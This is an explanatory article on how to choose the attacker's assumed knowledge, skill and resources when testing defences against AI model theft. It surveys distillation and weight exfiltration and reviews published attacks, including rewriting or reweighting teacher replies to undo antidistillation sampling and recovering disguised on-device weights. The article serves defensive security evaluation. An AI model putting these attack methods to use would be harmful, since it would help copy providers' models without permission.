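# Assuming an attacker as capable as the model provider when testing defences against model theft

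## Model theft and the attacker a security test assumes

Model theft is the copying of an AI model, or of its abilities, without permission from the organisation that trained it. To test a defence against it, a researcher usually plays the thief and reports how far the theft got. The result depends heavily on how much the researcher may know, do and spend. A common cautious choice is to assume an attacker with the expertise and resources of the organisation that trained the model. This choice combines several assumptions, and some can be true of a real attacker when others are not.

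### What a thief can take

A *model provider* is an organisation that trains a model and serves it to users. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, until the model performs well, and anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. Most users don't have them. Instead, they send text to the provider's computers through an *API* (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another), receive the model's reply, and pay by use. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing, attributes the rise of such services to training's need for large datasets, experts to label data and choose settings, and long computation.

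RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect model weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both models are now outdated, but the gap between training and running costs still explains why a thief would want a model. The *cost of building* is what an attacker would have to pay to train a comparable model without stealing one, and a thief who only wants to save money has no reason to spend more than that on the theft. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, costs much less than training from scratch.

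*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. It began as a way to make small, cheap models out of large ones, and it becomes theft when the provider has not agreed to it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the attacker collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the replies, and fine-tunes a student on the resulting pairs. Replies that show the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable, because the student then learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. The attacker can do all of this through ordinary accounts, without a break-in. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published warnings about unauthorised distillation in February 2026. Older work calls it model extraction or model stealing, and *A Systematic Survey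 of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "target model" and "substitute model" for teacher and student.

A distilled student model imitates its teacher but does not become a copy of it. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, tested how close a thief could get by training with perfect knowledge of the victim's methods and data. They ran the victim's own training procedure twice. Random starting values, the random order of the data and small inconsistencies in the chips' arithmetic were enough to make the two resulting models differ.

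*Weight exfiltration*, the copying of a model's weights out of the provider's systems, gives the thief the model itself. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts). The thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Providers defend against exfiltration with computer security. The weights of leading models fill terabytes, which makes bulk copying easier to notice. Against distillation, providers can use an *antidistillation defence*, which changes a model's outputs to make them less useful for training a student, ideally without making them worse for customers.

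### Writing down the attacker

A *threat model* describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a paper on image classifiers and the altered pictures that fool them, explains why to write one down. Without one, either no experiment or almost any experiment could refute the claim that a defence works.

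Suppose a rival firm sells a coding assistant and has opened a few accounts with a provider. Its goal is a student that writes code nearly as well as the teacher, not an exact copy. It knows only what is in the provider's public documentation and what it can notice in the replies, so it may suspect that the provider tampers with outputs but can't say how. It can call the API and fine-tune a freely downloadable model. Libon and colleagues divide the attacker's budget into a *query budget*, the number of calls it can make, and a *data budget*, the number of distinct prompts it has. If the firm has 20,000 coding tasks and can pay for 60,000 calls, it can ask for three solutions to each task and keep one that works. With 10,000 calls, it would have to leave at least half of its tasks unused.

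Libon and colleagues count only calls and prompts when measuring the resources an attacker uses. They do not count anything the attacker does on its own machines, including training the student, because the provider has no control over it.

*DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for comparing defences, describes nearly the same firm: API access, a base model to serve as student, and computing power for fine-tuning. The attacker in its tests does much less than such a firm could, asking each question once and training on the replies verbatim. The measured effect seems closer to an upper bound on a defence's effectiveness than to the lower bound the paper presents it as, because a defence that stops this attacker may not stop one that tries harder.

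Small changes to the threat model can reverse the result of a security test. Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling, a defence that shifts the teacher's choice of words toward text that harms a student trained on it. In the original test, the attacker made one call for each of 5,231 school mathematics problems, and the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% but also cut the teacher's by 20%. The retest let the attacker clean up the replies and make twice as many calls on the same problems. At the three mildest of five settings, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy. The models were small (the student had three billion weights), and the attacker could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easier in school mathematics than in most tasks an attacker would want to copy. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to large commercial models, but the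 dependence on the attacker's budget probably does.

Many researchers do not state what they assume about the attacker. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and finds that only a small share explicitly defined a threat model. Some defined one but ran experiments that did not follow it.

### What "as capable as the provider" contains

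An attacker could match the provider in knowledge of the defence, skill, computing power and data, or access. Matching the provider's knowledge means knowing everything about how the defence works except replaceable secrets such as keys. Matching its skill means training and adapting models as well as its staff do. Computing power means chips, and data means the text or tasks to train on. The attacker may have access only to the public API, or also to an internal system or the server that holds the weights.

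A *matched attacker* has the same skill, computing power, data and knowledge of the defence as the provider. The definition excludes access because an attacker with the provider's full access would already have the weights. Testers who assume a matched attacker therefore still have to specify how much access that attacker has to the provider's systems.

An engineer who designed an antidistillation defence and has since left the company knows the defence as well as anyone, but has no cluster, the mass of linked chips that large-scale training takes. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, but that a thief without these might sell it to someone who has them. Two attackers who are each far less capable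 than the provider can come much closer to matching it together.

A rival laboratory, by contrast, trains its own models, perhaps as well as the provider does, but it sees only the public API and has to guess how the defence works from the replies. A company that rents out computing power may own more chips than the provider but employ nobody who has trained a large model. An intruder who controls the server with the weights doesn't need to know how to train a model, because they can simply run the copy.

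Published tests also combine different levels of skill, resources and access. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the attacker against gpt-oss, a model whose weights their employer, OpenAI, was about to release to the public. They were studying misuse in biology and cybersecurity rather than theft. They used OpenAI's most effective internal methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and assumed an adversary who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. Their "worst-case" attacker therefore held the weights from the start and matched the provider in one kind of skill, but had fewer resources.

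### Worst case, and equal to the provider

People use "worst case" to describe very different attackers. The strongest has no limits. Carlini and colleagues note that such an attacker could alter a model's weights or plant a backdoor, and would trivially get past any defence. In model theft, the equivalent is someone who can bribe any employee and open any server. Changes to the API's outputs would make no difference to that person, so a test that assumed such an attacker would give every antidistillation defence a score of zero.

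A stated threat model lets testers measure a defence against the strongest attacker within the stated limits. Carlini and colleagues want testers to imagine this attacker as "infinitely thorough", spending as much time as the best attack takes. They also hold that an attack outside those limits may teach something useful but does not break the defence, because the designers never claimed that the defence would withstand such an attack.

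Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, put the same idea into a formula for distillation, which in simplified notation reads:

$$\min_{R\,:\,d(R,T)\le\varepsilon}\quad \max_{S\,:\,d(S,R)\le\rho}\quad \text{average of } v(x,y) \text{ under } S$$

Here $v(x,y)$ measures how much the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$ helps train a student, and $d$ measures how far one distribution of replies departs from another. The provider moves first and releases a defended model, $R$, whose outputs may depart from those of the undefended model, $T$, by no more than $\varepsilon$. The student then chooses which of the released replies to concentrate on, and this choice, $S$, may depart from $R$'s outputs by no more than $\rho$. The "max" is the best the student can do within that limit, so it represents the strongest attacker the threat model allows. For most real systems, nobody can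 compute this maximum exactly, so testers try several attacks and report the best one they find.

An attacker as capable as the provider may be stronger than any thief the provider will ever meet. But such an attacker may also be weaker than the threat model allows, because a threat model that sets no limit on skill includes attackers more skilled than the provider's own staff.

The difference between an attacker as capable as the provider and the worst possible attacker matters most when the provider runs the test. Its staff can give the mock attacker every detail of the defence and, if management agrees, the use of the whole cluster, but they cannot give it skill they do not have. In *Schneier's Law*, the security writer Schneier observes that anyone, from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can design a system they cannot break themselves, and that people then mistake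 this for evidence that nobody can. An attacker as capable as the provider is often the strongest one the provider can field, so it would be wrong to report it as the worst case. Outside testers can make the mock attacker more skilled, but only as skilled as the best people who agree to try.

"Worst case" can also refer to an attacker's knowledge, skill or budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, justifies studying attackers with full knowledge of a system as a way to test against "worst-case adversaries". Such attackers are the worst case for knowledge, but they could have modest talent and a small budget. Wallace and colleagues came closer to a worst case for skill, but with a cap on spending.

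### Passive and adaptive attackers

A threat model that grants the attacker broad powers does little good if the attacker in the test doesn't use them. A *passive attacker* trains on the defended model's replies unchanged, while an *adaptive attacker* changes its method in response to the defence. In the formula of Allouah and colleagues, $\rho=0$ describes a passive student (the model the attacker trains), and a larger $\rho$ gives more weight to the replies that teach the student most. They tested a modest kind of adaptation, in which the student received the same replies as a passive one, made no further calls, and only gave the more useful replies more weight in training. On two standard sets of mathematics problems, and against leading defences, the student's accuracy was roughly 50% higher in relative terms than under passive testing. They call the leakage they measured a lower bound,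 which seems right, since any attacker with more options could also use this method.

An attacker can adapt to a defence without inside knowledge. Antidistillation sampling often left visibly repetitive passages in the teacher's replies. In the original test, students trained on the more heavily altered replies did worse than an undistilled student, which suggested that the replies were useless to a thief. Libon and colleagues removed the repetition without making extra calls or knowing how the defence worked. Students trained on the cleaned replies then beat the undistilled student at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

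A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a stronger attacker might have succeeded. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) presents a defence that alters the style of the teacher's reasoning. The paper first tests whether DIPPER, a paraphrasing program that replaces words and reorders sentences, can undo the change, and the student trained on the paraphrased text still does badly. The paper argues that a paraphraser of this kind cannot reliably undo changes to the larger structure of a text, so it also tests a stronger attacker that uses a general-purpose language model with 14 billion weights. An attacker as capable as the provider would have a far more capable model than that.

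DIPPER's failure does not show that another tool would also fail. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because the testers made a correctable error in applying them, and that people who have just put great effort into a defence find it easy to believe in it. A single successful attack proves that an attacker can beat the defence under the stated conditions, but how much a failed attack proves depends on the testers' effort and skill.

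## Assuming the attacker knows how the defence works

Knowledge of the defence is the easiest of a matched attacker's advantages to supply in a test, because the designers only have to explain the defence to the mock attacker. Real thieves start without that knowledge, and a provider will normally try to keep it from them. Cryptographers have debated since the nineteenth century whether a designer may rely on such secrecy, and they usually answer that only the key should have to stay secret.

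### Keys and methods

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The system here means the tables, codebooks or machines, but not the key, which is the word or number that users choose to set up the cipher. The third requirement is that users can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

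Kerckhoffs's reason was practical. An army has to give its codebook to many officers, and it may lose the book in any battle one of them fights, even if all of them are loyal. Kerckhoffs tells of a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. Users who lose a key can agree on a new one, and the old key reveals nothing about it. Replacing a lost method is harder because they have to invent another, look for weaknesses in it, issue new equipment and retrain everyone, and the new method can leak in the same way. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the requirement about changing keys.

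Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), built the same assumption into a mathematical theory: "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows every transformation the cipher can perform and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon expected readers to call this unrealistic and gave two answers. One was that ignorance of the method is worth less than it seems. An enemy who can't tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as one more part of the key. Shannon's formula for the amount of intercepted text that pins down a unique solution shows how little this adds:

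$$N \approx \frac{H(K)}{D}$$

Here $N$ is the number of letters, $H(K)$ is the logarithm of the number of equally likely keys, and $D$ measures how predictable the language is (about 0.7 for English). For a cipher that swaps each letter for another, Shannon put $N$ at about 30. If the enemy must consider three equally likely types of cipher with equally many keys, $H(K)$ rises by $\log_{10} 3 \approx 0.48$, which adds less than one letter to $N$. The formula assumes the enemy has unlimited time, so it doesn't measure the extra labour.

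Shannon's other answer was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because users must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. He also pointed out that a system with only one possible key provides no secrecy, since an enemy who knows the system can decipher a message exactly as the intended receiver does.

### What plays the part of the key

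Applying this to a model means finding the part of the defence that the provider could replace after a leak. Depending on the defence, that part may be a random seed (a number from which a program derives its random choices), a secret transformation of the weights, or a private proxy model. Antidistillation sampling relies on a proxy, which stands in for the thief's student model so that the provider can predict what would harm the student.

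Some of these make better keys than others. A provider can draw a new seed with almost no effort. Making a new proxy takes more work. The new proxy also has to resemble real students, as the old one did, so an attacker who has the old one could probably predict much of what the new one will do.

Some defences have no replaceable part. The simplest ones for image classifiers round the model's confidence scores (its estimates of how likely each answer is), or withhold the scores and return only the top answer. Shannon's reasoning implies that these defences provide no secrecy, but a defence can permanently destroy information, whereas a cipher must be reversible so that the receiver can read the message. An attacker who knows how the defence works therefore still can't recover scores that the provider never sent.

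However, the thief may not need the missing information. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested both measures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The best copy of the undefended model classified 87.42% of the pictures correctly. That figure was 87.45% with rounding and 85.24% when the model returned only its top answer.

### A ladder of knowledge

Four levels of attacker knowledge are enough to sort most tests. An unaware attacker assumes the model's outputs are unaltered. A suspicious attacker has noticed something odd, or assumes that providers tamper with outputs, but doesn't know how. An informed attacker knows the method but not the key, and a fully informed attacker knows both. The matched attacker is at the informed level. An engineer who leaves with the current key is fully informed until the provider changes the key.

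QUEEN, proposed by Chen and colleagues, is an early example of a defence whose threat model assumes the attacker knows the method. The provider watches for queries that together cover too much of a class, and then answers with scores meant to make the thief's copy worse. It first estimates the copy's current scores, $c$, by training several stand-ins for the copy and averaging the answers of a random selection of them. If the true scores are $t$, the provider returns roughly $2c - t$, which is as far from $c$ as $t$ is but in the opposite direction, so training on these scores pushes the copy away from the truth. The stand-ins and the random selection have to stay secret, like a key, because anyone who knew $c$ could largely solve for $t$.

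An unaware attacker who trained on QUEEN's scores got a copy that was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. A suspicious attacker can discard the scores and train on only the top answer, which produced a copy with 81.17% accuracy. The best attack by an informed attacker, which tries to reconstruct the true scores, reached 84.24%, close to the 87.42% reached when the model had no defence. Nearly all of QUEEN's protection in this test therefore depended on the attacker not noticing it. The defence also lowered the accuracy of the provider's own model from 92.74% to 90.01%. Another attack in the comparison starts by inferring from the outputs which defence the provider uses, so an attacker may learn about the defence without any leak.

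Knowing the method made a much larger difference in a study of models that run on customers' own devices. Some providers fine-tune a public model on private data and ship the result to a device whose owner can inspect its memory. A sealed part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, can hide the weights from the owner, but it is too slow to run the whole model. Designers therefore disguise the weights, give the heavy multiplication to the ordinary graphics chip, and let the sealed part correct the result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

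$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

$W$ is a table of true weights. $S$ changes a few scattered entries, $L$ adds a simple pattern across the whole table, $D$ rescales the columns, and $\Pi$ shuffles them. The key is the choice of $S$, $L$, $D$ and $\Pi$.

The attacker in this study knows the formula, owns the device, and records the disguised weights each time the key changes. The attacker also has the public base model and at most 1% of the task data. Zhou and colleagues tested this attack on four tasks and four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. The copies averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91.11% for an attacker given the undisguised weights. An attacker who started from the disguised weights without changing them first got only about 40%, and one who ignored them and fine-tuned the public model got 62.51%.

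The informed attack works because fine-tuning leaves the weights close to those of the public model. If each column is pictured as an arrow, shuffling and rescaling the columns do not change the arrows' directions, and the two additions obscure them only slightly. The attacker can therefore match the disguised columns to the public ones and work out most of the key.

Kerckhoffs's remedy is to change the key, but Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing it more often can weaken the protection here. Every new key disguises the same weights, so each change gives the attacker another view of them, and the attack needs at least four views to remove $L$. Kerckhoffs also called the freedom to change keys a deceptive advantage, though he worried that an army could not rely on changing them during a long campaign.

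The defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* uses a secret key, but an attacker doesn't need it. When a detector flags a user as a likely thief, the provider adjusts the model's internal activity so that its reasoning takes one of four styles: informal thinking aloud, an irrelevant digression, a false start followed by a correction, or dense jargon. Other users get normal replies. The key, combined with details such as the account and the time, determines the style of each reply, so someone who sends the same prompt repeatedly has no stable pattern to filter out.

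The designers used a teacher with 12 billion weights and four students with roughly 3 to 8 billion. On two sets of mathematics problems, the mixture of styles lowered the students' accuracy by about 6 to 12%. Digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy by up to 32%. The designers also tried adding an instruction forbidding jargon to the prompt. In the example they give, this defeated a version of the defence that relied on prompts, but not the version that acts on the model's internal activity.

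Rewriting the replies afterwards was much more effective. The designers did this with a 14-billion-weight language model, which they asked for plain, consistent reasoning without describing the four styles. Students learned easily from the rewritten text. Replies in the three longer styles became especially useful, which the designers attribute to their detail. The experiments ran on a single graphics card, so this attacker needed neither inside knowledge nor much computing power. The key hides which style will come next, but a thief who rewrites every reply doesn't need to predict the style.

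This defence also depends on keeping the detector's rules secret. Student models did markedly worse only when the provider altered at least 75% of the replies, and at 50% or below they did about as well as with no defence. An attacker who knew the rules well enough to keep half of its requests from being flagged would therefore lose very little. The designers assumed a working detector and did not test one.

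The table compares the three defences by what the attacker knows. The percentages show the accuracy of the thief's copy, except in the last column, which shows the change in the student's accuracy.

| Attacker | Altered scores, Chen and colleagues | Disguised weights, Zhou and colleagues | Altered style, *Antidistillation is Cheap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 10% | about 40% | 6 to 12% lower |
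| Suspicious | 81% | 63%, from the public model alone | easy to distil after rewriting |
| Informed | 84% | about 90% | only the prompt instruction, which failed |
| Fully informed | not tested | 91% | not tested |

### Defences that passed their designers' tests

Many defences against adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly to make an image classifier go wrong, have failed once an attacker took account of them. The standard attacks follow the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to a picture would mislead the model most. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that some defences only made this calculation fail. Pictures that fooled the model still existed, and attacks designed around the particular obstacle could find them. The paper's attacks got past seven of the nine defences it examined, all of which ICLR, a leading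 machine-learning conference, had accepted that year.

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide to testing cites a paper that bypassed ten methods of detecting altered pictures. Adaptive attacks became more widely used in testing, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still defeated thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test against adaptive attackers. Those designers knew how their own defences worked, so their attacks probably lacked skill or effort.

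Work on model theft can leave the same gap. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes the rows and columns of the weights. It held copies to 62.23% accuracy on average, about what the public model alone gives an attacker. They tested it with their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new disguise, and they explicitly do not claim general security. The copy's accuracy also varied widely by model and task, from 22% below that of the fine-tuned public model to 31% above it, in relative terms. An attacker who knew about the mixing might do better, but the evidence so far doesn't show by how much.

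### Secrecy as delay

Kerckhoffs rejected an argument that a provider might also make, that thieves don't have its design documents and every week they spend working out a defence is a week gained. In his time, some people held that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that some messages stay valuable for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has solved one message, it can read every later one in the same key at once.

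Both arguments also apply to model theft. A thief can store the model's replies and clean them up later, after learning how the defence works, and changing the defence does not protect replies the provider has already sent. A cleaning method that works on one batch will also work on the next with little extra effort.

Models go out of date quickly, and if a stolen model would be worth little in a year, a defence that holds for a year provides most of the protection needed. The style defence is also meant to waste the thief's money, since a thief may pay for the replies and train a student on them before discovering that they are spoiled. A careful thief would limit that loss by training on a small sample first. Kerckhoffs himself allowed that many ingenious methods would do for a brief exchange of letters between a few people, and the same may be true of a defence that a small team runs for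 a few weeks.

A provider can keep its method secret and still test the defence against an attacker who knows the method. Any delay from secrecy then adds to the protection measured in the test. If the defence works only against attackers who don't know the method, the provider should claim only that it delays attackers, and should state how long an attacker of a given skill would need to work out the method.

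The software in *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) scatters and shuffles a model's weights in the memory of rented chips, so that someone who reads the raw memory from outside can't easily reassemble them. The record of where each piece lies serves as the key, and the threat model excludes attackers who can read it. Jain and colleagues are careful to describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Others can check such a claim once it includes an estimate of the hours or money needed to reassemble the weights.

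## Assuming the attacker is as skilled at training models

An attacker can know exactly how a defence works and still not be good enough at training models to get past it. Skill here means how the attacker uses the teacher's replies, including which ones it trains on, how it cleans them and what further training it gives the student. Most published tests of antidistillation defences have used an attacker with very little skill. In 2026 several research groups repeated some of these tests with more skilled attackers, and the defences did much worse.

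### What a test with a passive attacker can prove

The attacker in *DistillGuard* is about as simple as possible. It fine-tuned a student with 7 billion weights on a 14-billion-weight teacher's replies to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Three of the nine defences paraphrased the replies, each at a different strength, and three replaced 5, 15 or 30% of them with wrong ones. Two more capped the length of a reply, and the last returned only the final answer, without any reasoning.

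The paper divides the score of a student trained on defended replies by the score of one trained on undefended replies, so a ratio of 1 means the defence had no effect. Nine defences tested on three benchmarks give 27 ratios, and 26 lie between 0.93 and 1.03. Many of these differences are probably due to chance. For example, removing the reasoning appeared to raise the student's programming score from 91.5% to 93.9%, but that is a difference of four problems out of 164. The one large effect was in mathematics, where removing the reasoning cut the student's accuracy from 67.8% to 31.4%. It also cut the accuracy of the teacher's own replies from 78.4% to 12.6%, which few paying customers would accept.

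The paper's description of its results as a lower bound on the defences' effectiveness conflicts with two later passages, which call them an upper bound on protection. The later passages are right, because a more skilled attacker can copy the passive one, try other methods as well, and keep the best student. If $s(a)$ is the student's score under method $a$, then

$$\max_{a}\; s(a)\;\ge\; s(\text{passive})$$

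and the defence prevents at most as much as the passive test suggests. The confusion may come from the name of the ratio, "distillation effectiveness", which is high when the theft succeeds. The passive result is a lower bound on the thief's success.

The bound is strict only for the student's score. A skilled attacker might also get more out of an undefended teacher. The ratio could then rise or fall, because both its numerator and its denominator would increase.

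A passive test can therefore show that a defence fails but not that it works. Paraphrasing did nothing against the weakest attacker, so nobody needs to test it against a stronger one. Removing the reasoning did work against that attacker in mathematics, but the paper suggests that a better attacker might respond by training the student to find its own reasoning towards the correct final answers.

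### How antidistillation sampling works

Most of the stronger tests use the same defence, described in *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025). It aims to make a teacher's replies harmful to a student trained on them while keeping them useful to customers. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the provider's software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes the probabilities just before the draw.

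A small proxy model stands in for the thief's student. The provider chooses a task to protect and measures the proxy's *loss* on that task, a number that rises as the proxy gets worse. Ideally, the provider would give the proxy a trial training step on every possible next token and see which ones raised the loss, but doing this at every position in every reply would be far too slow.

Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. A small training step on token $x$ changes the loss roughly in proportion to

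$$\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

Here $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's weights and $\ell$ for its loss. The first gradient is the direction in which changing the weights makes the proxy worse most quickly, and the second is the direction that makes token $x$ likelier. The product is large when the two directions agree. It is also symmetrical, so the provider can turn the question round. It moves the weights slightly in the harmful direction, once, and saves the result as a second, slightly worse copy of the proxy. Then it asks which tokens this copy finds likelier than the original does:

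$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon},\qquad g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$$

Running both copies once gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that training on the token would probably harm the proxy, and the provider hopes that it would harm the thief's student too. The provider then draws the next token from

$$p(x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(x;\theta_T)+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\Big)$$

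where $\theta_T$ stands for the teacher's weights, $\tau$ (the temperature) sets how random the teacher's choices normally are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and the teacher is choosing between two words, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the second word is more harmful and $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 1 for it and 0 for the first, its probability rises from 40% to about 64%. With $\lambda$ halved, it rises only to about 52%. If the teacher had been 99% sure of the first word, the full-strength defence would raise the second only from 1% to about 3%. The defence therefore changes the probabilities mostly where the teacher is unsure.

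The original test of antidistillation sampling used a teacher with 7 billion weights. The proxy and the student had 3 billion each but came from different model families. The test compared the method with raising the temperature, which also spoils replies. Making the student worse than one that had never seen the replies meant cutting the teacher's accuracy to 20% with a higher temperature, but only to 70% with antidistillation sampling. That is a large advantage, but the student in this test did not try to counter the defence.

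The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the proxy. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-weight proxy with one half its size, the teacher's accuracy at the same $\lambda$ fell from 82% to 21%, and they had to cut $\lambda$ almost in half to make the teacher usable again.

### A student that chooses what to learn from

In the game of Allouah and colleagues, described above, the provider chooses a defended model $R$ that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the undefended teacher $T$, and the student chooses an emphasis $S$ that stays within $\rho$ of $R$. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over possible replies $y$ and averaged over prompts $x$:

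$$d(S,R)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y S(y|x)\,\log\frac{S(y|x)}{R(y|x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match, and infinite if $S$ gives any weight to a reply that $R$ would never produce. The second property reflects a limit on this thief, who can favour some replies over others but cannot invent new ones.

When the other side's choice is fixed, the best response of each has a simple form:

$$S^*(y|x)\propto R(y|x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)},\qquad R^*(y|x)\propto T(y|x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

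The student multiplies the weight of each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's training value, $v$, and the provider makes valuable replies rarer by the same kind of factor. The strength of the student's adjustment, $\eta$, can be larger when $\rho$ is larger, and the strength of the provider's, $\lambda$, can be larger when $\varepsilon$ is larger. With $\eta=1$, a reply worth one unit more than another gets about 2.7 times the emphasis, and with $\eta=0$ the student is passive. If $v$ measures how much training on a reply would lower the proxy's loss, antidistillation sampling approximates the provider's best response. The original test therefore paired a provider that was close to its best response with a passive student.

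In the experiments, the only difference between the two students was that the adaptive one weighted the replies by their estimated value and the passive one did not. To estimate that value, an attacker needs some solved problems of its own and a working knowledge of how training changes a model. The teacher had 7 billion weights and the student 3 billion, as in the original test. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH is a set of harder problems from competitions. The ± figures are standard errors over three runs.

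| Problems and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to write replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% ± 1.5 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, product-of-experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% ± 1.2 | 1.64× |
| MATH, no defence | 61.8% | 15.2% ± 0.3 | 15.3% ± 0.4 | 1.00× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% ± 1.3 | 13.5% ± 1.0 | 3.85× |
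| MATH, product-of-experts | 60.1% | 9.0% ± 2.9 | 12.9% ± 1.1 | 2.33× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by about 23 percentage points but the adaptive student's by only about 5. It also lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 5 points and made replies take almost three times as long to generate. Against this modestly skilled attacker, then, honest customers lost as much accuracy as the thief did. Choosing among replies did not help the student when there was no defence, which suggests that the adaptive student was undoing the defence and had not simply found a better way to train.

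The MATH results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Even without a defence, the student was right only about 15% of the time, which leaves little room for differences. Antidistillation sampling still lowered the adaptive student's accuracy by 1.8 points, but this is less than twice the combined standard error, so the remaining protection could be close to zero.

*Product-of-experts*, the other defence in the table, comes from the same framework. It uses a cheaper guess at the value of a reply, namely how much likelier the teacher finds it than the proxy does, since such a reply probably contains something the proxy has not learned. Putting this guess into the provider's best response gives

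$$R^*(y|x)\;\propto\;T(y|x)^{1-\gamma}\,P(y|x)^{\gamma}$$

where $P$ is the proxy and $\gamma$ is the strength of the defence. The provider multiplies the two models' probabilities, so a token needs support from both to stay likely. This takes one run of the proxy per token, where antidistillation sampling takes two, and no gradients.

A provider that looked only at the passive results for GSM8K would choose antidistillation sampling, which held the student's accuracy 5 points lower than product-of-experts did. Against the adaptive student, product-of-experts did better by 2 points, which is about one standard error and so no real difference. It also took much less compute to run. A language model that graded how easily a reader could check the reasoning gave higher grades to the product-of-experts replies, and its grades agreed well with a person's in a sample of 30.

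Allouah and colleagues raised the same concern for readers about a third defence, which rewrites the teacher's reasoning. Its designers reported that it cut a student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% with no loss for the teacher. But in the training data they published, the median length of the reasoning had fallen from 240 words to two. Most of the protection probably came from withholding the reasoning, as in *DistillGuard*.

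Discarding obviously broken replies closed only part of the gap between the passive and adaptive students. In a separate run, Allouah and colleagues let the passive student discard replies with long repetitions or characters from the wrong script. This raised its accuracy by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling and 5.5 points under product-of-experts. The adaptive student, which discarded nothing, still scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher than the filtered passive student.

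A little skill on the attacker's part can also change which of two defences looks stronger. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on to the teacher that builds in the harmful changes before anyone uses the model. It adds about a fifth to the time per batch of replies, whereas antidistillation sampling more than tripled it. Against a passive student on GSM8K, the add-on protected better than antidistillation sampling at all four strengths tested. When the attacker discarded the fifth of the replies that its own model scored as least natural, the add-on still did better at the two milder strengths, but antidistillation sampling did better at the two stronger ones. At the strongest setting, discarding replies raised the student's accuracy by 10.4 points under the add-on and by 2.7 under antidistillation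 sampling. These figures come from single runs, and the experiments did not include attackers who paraphrase the replies or check the answers.

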